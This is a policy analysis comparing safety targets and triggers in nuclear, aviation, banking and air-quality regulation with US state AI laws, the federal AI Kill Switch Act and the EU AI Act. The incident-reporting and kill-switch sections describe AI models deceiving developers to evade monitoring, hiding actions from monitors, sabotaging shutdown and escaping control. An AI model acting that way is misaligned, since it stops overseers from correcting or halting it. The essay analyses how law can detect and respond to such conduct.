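British law sets a safety target without using a number. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A £3 million valve that would prevent an expected £1 million of harm would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but a British court might still require it. In a prosecution, the Act requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

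Regulators can add upper and lower numerical limits to a general duty to reduce risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The NRC's advisers proposed a similar pair of limits in 1980. To decide which further safety measures were worth the money, they suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death.

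The 1974 duty already applied to North Sea oil platforms when Piper Alpha exploded on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Night-shift workers had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. At the time, government inspectors checked platforms against detailed rules. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded in 1990 that operators should instead have to examine their own hazards and justify their precautions to a regulator.

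Regulations in 1992 put this into effect, and later versions keep the same design. An operator must submit a safety case that identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluates the risks and shows that its precautions meet the legal standard. It may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the safety case. It must also have independent specialists check safety-critical equipment, revise the case when the platform changes and review it at least every five years.

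An accepted safety case does not guarantee that a platform stays in the condition described. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, each of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found wide variation in how well companies maintained safety-critical equipment. A safety case can also be wrong from the start. After a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed 14 people, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the fire hazard. Both findings suggest that inspectors should examine the equipment as well as the paperwork.

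This kind of target requires less data than the nuclear goals, so it is easier to apply to AI. A court could ask whether a developer had omitted an affordable precaution, such as encrypting its model's weights, without knowing the probability of a theft. But British inspectors can draw on decades of agreed good practice for valves, alarms and evacuation, while AI developers have fewer settled practices. A platform also changes much more slowly than a model that its developer updates every few weeks, so a review every five years would miss several generations of models.

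### The one-in-a-billion figure in aviation

US aviation regulations require catastrophic failures of a large aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". As Koessler and colleagues note, 1988 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put this at no more than one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. As with the nuclear goals, the number appears in a document that interprets the law, not in the binding text.

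Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft's systems might fail catastrophically in 100 different ways. Dividing the risk equally among them gives each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

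No manufacturer could test an aircraft for long enough to confirm directly that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and any one of them can keep the aircraft flying, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA reviews the manufacturer's calculation or delegates the review to company engineers.

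The result of a safety assessment depends on its assumptions. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after faulty data from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, so it had not classified the malfunction as catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion requirement for catastrophic failures therefore did not apply.

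For AI, the assumption of independence is especially doubtful. A developer might use a second model to check the first one's answers, but two models with similar training are likely to miss the same dangerous requests. If each misses one in 1,000, the pair could miss anything between one in 1,000 and one in a million. Aviation regulators already treat software differently from hardware for a related reason. They generally ask for evidence of a disciplined development process rather than the probability of a programming error, and the process has to be stricter when an error would be more dangerous.

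Heavy use makes some failure rates easier to measure for AI than for aircraft. A chatbot used for 100 million hours a week would pass 3 billion hours in 30 weeks, which is enough to measure how often ordinary users receive a common kind of harmful answer. Data from ordinary use is much less informative about attacks by skilled groups, because attackers look for weak points that ordinary users never reach. The count also has to restart, at least in part, with each new model.

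### Banks and prompt corrective action

Bank supervision offers the longest test of a trigger with fixed consequences. A bank's capital, the value of what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. In 1991, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, Congress ordered regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital fell, a procedure called prompt corrective action.

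GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the steps. In 2011 they included these ratios:

| Category | Capital as a share of all assets | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | Limits on some volatile deposits |
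| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | Must carry out a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | Regulators can also order changes such as dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Any level | Closure, generally within 90 days |

Failing one ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. The two columns of ratios differ because risk-weighting counts safe assets, such as government bonds, for less than risky loans. The bank calculates and reports its capital every quarter, and examiners visit to check its condition.

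Between January 2006 and September 2010, a period that included the 2007 financial crisis, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the main purpose of the procedure was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without setting off the trigger, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower under the procedure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

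GAO compared only banks that failed, so its comparison doesn't count the failures that the procedure prevented by giving banks a reason to hold more capital. Officials told GAO that banks often kept more than the minimum to avoid the trigger. Regulators also valued the 90-day limit because it gave them time to find buyers and helped state officials resist pressure to keep a failing bank open. The evidence therefore shows that the trigger did little once a bank was in serious trouble, but it doesn't show how many banks the trigger kept out of trouble.

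The trigger came late because capital falls only after managers have made bad loans, borrowers have stopped paying, and the bank has lost money. Early in 2007, problem loans and foreclosed property made up 1.29% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.64% at similar healthy banks. Two years later, the figures were 10.13% and 2.67%. Nearly half of the banks that failed after going through the procedure had spent two quarters or less in the lower categories.

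Supervisors usually knew about a bank's problems long before it failed. GAO examined 252 failed banks and found that 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed. Half of those had been on the list for at least 631 days. Yet nothing required the supervisors to act on what they knew. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. The proportion fell to about 22% among later failures, so supervisors became quicker during the crisis.

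GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) had warned Congress that, in a sample of 72 weak banks, examiners had identified serious problems with earnings at 71% and with assets at 61% at least a year before the date on which the study measured weak capital. GAO proposed a "tripwire" system with several stages, the first of which would apply when a bank had poor internal controls but had not yet lost money. Regulators objected that they could not reduce the quality of management to a number and that they needed discretion. The 1991 law made action compulsory mainly for low capital. It also required regulators to set standards for management and assets, but it let them choose whether to act when a bank fell short, and they made little use of that power.

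An earlier trigger would have caused more false alarms. GAO acknowledged in 2011 that a sensitive threshold would force some healthy banks to take expensive, unnecessary measures, while an insensitive one would miss banks in trouble. It still recommended that regulators consider triggers other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it, according to later GAO testimony.

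Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in March 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that both had strong capital measures in 2022. Supervisors had identified concerns at both banks as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions. GAO then asked Congress to require triggers based on indicators other than capital, such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management, and still lists the recommendation as open.

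This record gives more reason to doubt some AI triggers than others. An incident trigger resembles a capital ratio because both react to damage that has already begun. A capability trigger is meant to react earlier, as the bank watch lists did. But the watch lists achieved little because supervisors could choose whether to act on them. A capability trigger could fail in the same way if it leaves the response to the discretion of an official or the developer, even if the test gives plenty of warning.

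AI also lacks some of the features that made the bank trigger enforceable. Accounting rules define capital, every bank reports it on the same form, and examiners can demand the records behind it. A legislature could give AI developers similar reporting duties and inspectors similar powers. An equivalent of the capital ratio would be harder to create, because two laboratories can test the same model for the same ability and get different results.

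### Air quality and the consequences of missing a target

The US Clean Air Act combines targets and triggers. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air to the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits. The limits are targets because every area is supposed to meet them continuously. An area's failure to meet them triggers further duties.

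The limit set in 2015 for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, is 0.070 parts per million. State and local agencies measure the air with EPA-approved equipment. They record the highest eight-hour average for each day, take the fourth-highest of these daily values each year, and average those yearly figures over three years. An area with yearly figures of 0.072, 0.069 and 0.074 has an average of just over 0.071 and misses the target. Averaging prevents one unusually hot week from deciding the outcome, but it also delays the response.

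The EPA then designates the area as "nonattainment". The state must plan how to reach the limit, and large new factories must install the strictest controls and arrange for pollution cuts elsewhere that more than offset their own emissions. The Act classifies areas by how badly they miss the ozone limit, from "marginal", with three years to comply, to "extreme", with 20. An area that misses its deadline generally moves into the next class, which allows more time but imposes stricter duties. A state that fails to submit an adequate plan can lose federal highway money.

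National emissions of the main pollutants have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1970, according to the EPA, although the Clean Air Act's limits on cars and power plants account for part of that. Los Angeles still misses the ozone targets after half a century. Because missing a target leads to further duties rather than a shutdown, the law could set a demanding one without closing down the city's economy. This approach is attractive for AI because a target that nobody can yet meet would otherwise amount to a ban.

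The air rules also deal with a problem that a target for each company would miss. Ozone comes from millions of cars and factories, so the air can be unhealthy even when each one is within its own limit. Similarly, if ten AI developers each kept their yearly chance of contributing to a major cyberattack just below 1%, the combined risk to the public could still be almost 10%. A government could monitor harm across the whole industry, for instance by counting serious AI-assisted intrusions, and tighten every developer's duties when the count passed a limit.

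Such a scheme would work for harms that are frequent enough to count and that society can recover from, such as smog and most kinds of fraud and cybercrime. An engineered pandemic meets neither condition, and a three-year average would be useless against an event that must not happen even once.

### Safety management based on observed behaviour

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) proposes relying more on what AI systems do and less on what they are able to do. He argues that tests before release cannot cover every task, tool and setting involved in a system's later use, partly because some of the tools will not exist yet. Under his proposed "AI Safety Management System", independent assessors would continuously examine how systems behave in the real world. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy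 and exposure to the public. Developers who monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would have some legal protection.

Stoica is a co-founder of Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, and of other AI businesses, so he has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. His point about testing is still sound, and the bank record supports it. Regulators could identify failing banks earlier from information gathered during supervision than from the formal threshold. The record also shows a gap in his proposal, which does not specify what a regulator must do when the assessors find a problem.

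Stoica's comparison with crime is less convincing. He writes that society does not imprison everyone just because anyone could commit a crime. But the law restricts some dangerous capabilities, such as possessing explosives, before anyone is hurt, and Stoica himself cites the qualifications that drivers and doctors need. He also wants to limit regulation to conduct that would be illegal for a human. Taken strictly, that limit would rule out his own continuous assessments, since the law doesn't subject ordinary people to them.

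Aviation combines safety management with advance approval. Airlines collect reports of near misses and look for patterns in them, but their aircraft still have to be certified before they carry passengers. Stoica would similarly keep testing before release as a baseline, so he disagrees with supporters of capability tests mostly about emphasis. This matters most for rare disasters. Observation works well when small failures come before large ones, as when an unreliable valve leaks before it bursts, but a model that gives one competent group the missing step for a weapon might produce no earlier warning.

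Aviation regulators calculated their numerical target from past accidents. Severe nuclear accidents were too rare to provide a failure rate, so engineers built their estimates from the records of components. Many opponents of numerical targets for AI object that it has no accident statistics to support them. This objection is strong against aviation's method but applies less directly to nuclear power's. AI also lacks component records, so for now neither method can produce a trustworthy number for it.

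Regulators can apply existing targets to some uses of AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that an AI system inside a weapon or critical infrastructure should meet the thresholds that apply to any other part of it. They also reject average human performance as a substitute, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. Applying existing thresholds is sensible for a system with a defined job, such as controlling a valve in a reactor, but it sets no level for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no such job and whose worst failures may happen far from any regulated site.

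A legislature can set a safety target without putting a number on it. For about two decades, US officials licensed nuclear reactors without being able to calculate the overall risk. They assumed the worst about each hypothetical accident and required barriers against it. An AI regulator could likewise assume that thieves will try to steal a model's weights and that users will try to defeat its safeguards, and require protection against both. As with the early reactors, nobody would know how much risk remained.

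## Laws and bills that act when a threshold is crossed

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report certain incidents. Each developer chooses the level of danger at which its policy requires stronger safeguards, and none of the laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. A bill in Congress would let an official order a shutdown after an incident, a power the state laws do not include.

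California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this version as closer to California's law, though with a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The final version also dropped an earlier ban on deploying some dangerous models, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

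Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) consider its yearly independent audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and only five legislators voted against it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a safety policy starts a year later, as do the audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

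### Who the state laws cover

The three laws share their coverage thresholds. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures.

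The compute total includes later training as well as the first run. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it has crossed the threshold. The definition is less clear when a small company refines a frontier model that someone else released. A court could read it as adding the original run to the small company's total, which would make the company a frontier developer even though it did almost none of the training itself.

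Every frontier developer must report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model (such as its intended uses), and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety policy, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Because a model can be dangerous before release, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months.

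The penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under these clauses. Revenue does not reliably show what a company can build, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, but they concede in the act's findings that such companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

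New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists both limits among the main differences from California's law. The geographical limit will excuse few companies, because a commercial chatbot available across the country also operates in New York.

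New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The duty resembles a licence, but neither law lets officials refuse the filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large.

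### The incidents that developers must report

All three laws list the same four "critical safety incidents":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

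Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would not require a report until someone was hurt, and by then the developer could do little about the copy. California's legislators used a broader definition in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, where a theft of weights also counts if it leads to damage to or loss of property. But that definition only helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't extend the duty to report.

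The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the list further. It covers only the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

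A criminal who uses a model to attack a payments network and supervises each step could cause $2 billion of damage without crossing the threshold. The clause on cyberattacks excludes attacks with meaningful human oversight, and neither of the other clauses covers this one. Two unsupervised attacks that each cause $600 million of damage would not cross the threshold either, because the laws do not add separate incidents together. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

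A narrow list keeps officials from receiving hundreds of trivial reports and gives developers fairly clear notice of what the law requires. But writing a report is a small burden, so the duty to do it should apply at a low level of danger. Except when a model has deceived its developer, the state laws require a short report only after the kind of harm that would justify almost any emergency measure. Adding the theft of model weights to the list, whether or not anyone is injured, would produce few extra reports and would alert officials to a danger that nobody can later undo.

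### When the reporting deadline starts

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give the developer 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, a determination that one has occurred also starts the 72 hours.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose engineers find logs on 3 March that strongly suggest their model deceived them to avoid monitoring, and an internal investigation confirms it on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on 6 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it. The attorney general could reply that the developer discovered the incident when it found the logs, so the report was due on 18 March. The wording of SB 53 does not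 settle which date counts. Reports written within 72 hours will often contain mistakes, but this is a weak reason to prefer the longer deadline because all three laws let developers amend their reports.

If a developer discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty resembles an imminent-danger trigger but is narrower, because a danger that has not yet produced a critical safety incident does not start the 24 hours. The laws also give the authority no new power to act on the warning.

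Reports otherwise go to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or to the Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can pass reports to other parts of government, but none of the three laws lets them order a developer to withdraw a model or add a safeguard. The public will see only anonymised summaries, published yearly, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. So few companies train frontier models that officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying the companies.

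New York's office can also make rules that require further information, including what happened after an incident. California relies on its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, but legislators can ignore its recommendations. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could check this. Both considerations favour measures such as training compute over measures of danger.

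Under all three laws, detection depends almost entirely on the developer. Members of the public can report incidents, but they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory, and no state agency has a duty to test models. Employees are therefore the most important check. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against employees who disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law, and they require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the amended RAISE Act has no such protection.

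Under SB 53, if an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the deceptive model's logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

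### Thresholds that developers write themselves

The duty to report mostly applies after something has gone wrong. The state laws rely on developers' own frameworks for triggers that apply earlier. A framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how the developer applies safeguards in response, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must then comply with its framework, which turns a voluntary if-then commitment into a legal duty.

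The laws let each developer choose its own thresholds and tests. One developer's framework might call for extra safeguards when a model scores 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and another's when a model scores 90%. If both developers train models that score 75%, only the first must add safeguards to comply with the law, although the models may be equally dangerous.

A developer can also change its threshold. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The first developer could therefore raise its threshold from 60% to 80%, release its 75% model without the extra safeguards, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. No official can reject the justification. The attorney general might argue that the old version remained binding until the new one appeared, but none of the laws settles this. Publication still lets customers,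 employees and journalists compare the two versions, and a victim's lawyer could use the change as evidence after an accident.

Precise promises carry more legal risk for developers than vague ones. If a developer commits in its framework to finish a named test before release, the attorney general can check whether it did. A commitment to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to breach. New York's law may discourage the vaguest frameworks because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois only require them to describe how they approach it.

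Letting developers write the first frameworks fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues to start with principles. A test score fixed in a statute could be obsolete before the law took effect. But their advice depends on close outside monitoring. California and New York require a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but neither state's law requires an outsider to check whether the developer follows the framework.

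### What an Illinois auditor checks

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. It can read unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.

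The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. In the earlier example, the auditor would check whether the developer with the 60% threshold added its safeguards when the model scored 75%. The auditor could find that the developer with the 90% threshold also complied, without giving an opinion on whether 90% was too high. Financial auditors do similar work, but the companies they audit do not write their own accounting rules.

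Incident reporting is in a separate section of the Illinois law, so the auditor doesn't have to check directly whether the developer reported every incident on time. The auditor may still find missing reports, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. A legislature copying the Illinois law could close this gap by extending the audit to the whole act.

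The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

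Even with these limits, the audit improves on self-reporting. A developer that knows an outside auditor will read its records has a reason to keep them, and a signed finding that it ignored its own threshold would give the attorney general evidence for a penalty. The audit will be least useful where the framework is vague. Because the audit is yearly, a developer could also release several models before an auditor looked at the first.

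### How large the penalties are

In California, a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, applies when a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. California penalizes the same violations, and Illinois also penalizes failing to have the audit done. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

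If a framework required a developer to withdraw a model at a cost of $5 billion, California's maximum penalty for a single violation, $1 million, would be one five-thousandth of that cost. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so the total could be higher if a court treated each day as a separate violation. At that rate, 100 days of noncompliance would bring at most $100 million in penalties, or 2% of what the developer saved by not withdrawing the model.

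Penalties of this size can get developers to publish documents and send reports, because doing so costs less than a fine. They give a developer little reason to follow its framework when that would be expensive. Its reputation and the risk of lawsuits may give it a stronger reason. New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue over violations of these acts, but all three laws leave developers' duties under other laws in place.

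### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 by Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas), combines a target with a trigger. It would require companies to be able at all times to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. The details below come from the House draft of 13 July, which predates the bill's introduction.

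The target is a duty to maintain certain technical abilities. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. An inspector could check much of this by watching a company switch off a system. The draft bill does not itself require such drills, although the Secretary's rules could. Switching off a company's own servers would not stop a stolen copy of the system running elsewhere.

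The target and the trigger depend on each other. An order to shut down is useless if the company has no way to carry it out. If the company can shut down but isn't ordered to, the decision is left to the company, which would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster.

The bill covers a company that offers a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at the going price of cloud computing. As computing becomes cheaper, a threshold set in dollars corresponds to more operations. If an hour on one chip costs $2 and provides 1.5 × 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 7.5 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, the same money buys 1.5 × 10^26, and a model developed with an amount between the two figures is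 no longer covered.

These conditions do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, whereas the state laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use. They also seem not to cover a developer that publishes its model's weights but runs no service. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule every year and could widen them when doing so.

### What would allow a federal shutdown order

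The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds, and excludes events during structured tests:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by a system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
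- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than those in the state laws, and the other three kinds of incident require no harm. This lets the Secretary act early, but the last definition is very broad. A customer-service chatbot that offered discounts against its instructions might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill limits the Secretary's response by requiring any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. An order to shut down the chatbot's underlying model would clearly fail that test, but the Secretary would have a great deal of discretion in less obvious cases.

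The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the draft bill does not make that ability a condition for an order. The power would cover a system that hid an action from its monitors, but not a much more dangerous one that could help to build a weapon and had not yet been involved in a covered incident. When the Secretary makes the rules on technical abilities, the draft requires the Secretary to consider milder measures for a credible risk of an incident, such as slowing a system down or disabling one ability, but it does not allow orders in response to such a risk.

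A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. That is far too slow for a system that is escaping control, and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would suit the power better. However, the Secretary could issue subpoenas and investigate without waiting for the report.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating data, and warn users as far as it could. Officials would check compliance, and Congress would receive a report. When making the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company may depend on the system.

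The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The company would also have 60 days from the date of the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The draft does not specify how strong the evidence of an incident must be, so the court would probably apply the usual, fairly deferential test of whether the decision was reasonable given the information available.

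The mining law in the *Hodel* case set up a similar procedure, but a halt expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date, so a company could remain under the order for months during an appeal. Adding a fixed expiry date would be an easy improvement.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. This is far more than the state penalties, but it might not be enough by itself to make a company comply, because one that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose over $20 million in revenue each day the system was off. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

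The table compares the triggers in the three state laws and the federal draft.

| Trigger | Who detects it | Who decides | Standard of proof | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (California) | Mainly the developer | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Report; penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report |
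| Critical safety incident (New York, Illinois) | Mainly the developer | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Report; penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident with an imminent risk to life (all three states) | The developer | The developer | Discovery of the risk | 24 hours | Warning to a suitable authority |
| Capability threshold in a framework (all three states) | The developer's tests | The developer | Set by the framework | Set by the framework | The safeguards in the framework |
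| Covered incident (H.R. 9917) | The company or federal investigators | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | 15 days to report; action as soon as practicable after an order | Proportionate measures up to shutdown; up to $20 million a day for disobeying |

### Whether a judge should decide first

According to a reposted copy of Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, the government could use emergency powers to suspend a model only if it had a court order and the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

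The main reason to involve a judge is that an official could use a shutdown order to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival. Millions of people might lose a service they depend on before anyone reversed the order. A judge is harder to pressure and can require the government to produce evidence. A high threshold of harm reserves shutdown, the most disruptive measure, for the worst dangers. Early approval by a judge would also make the law easier to defend under the First Amendment.

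Critics can reply that the government may not be able to prove an imminent risk in time. If a model has disabled its own monitoring, the developer may not know what the model is doing, let alone show that more than 50 people are in danger. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the concealment would be enough for an order. An imminence requirement also excludes slower dangers, such as a model that gives a group usable instructions for a weapon that will take months to build. Anthropic would itself be subject to the power, so it has an interest in making the power hard to use, although this doesn't answer the arguments for involving a judge.

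The standard of proof is a more serious obstacle than delay. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in urgent cases, without hearing the other side, but they must still refuse if the evidence falls short.

A legislature could require less evidence to start a halt than to extend it. The three-month halt in the earlier example cost $5 billion, so a one-week halt would cost about $390 million. If a week is long enough to find and fix the fault, stopping would be worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 1,300, instead of 1 in 100. The law could therefore let an official order a week's suspension on fairly weak evidence, with the order expiring unless a judge found stronger grounds to extend it.

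## Laws and bills that require a safe condition or forbid an unsafe one

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to keep assessing and reducing serious risks as long as the models are on the market, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The legislatures of California and New York voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban is in force. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would go further and outlaw superintelligence.

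### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models, whose risks could cause significant harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure those abilities before training, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

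A developer can estimate the figure in advance by multiplying together the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

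The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It could use this power to apply the stricter duties to a small but unusually capable model, as o1-mini was in 2024. The US state laws include no such power, although their fixed threshold gives companies more certainty.

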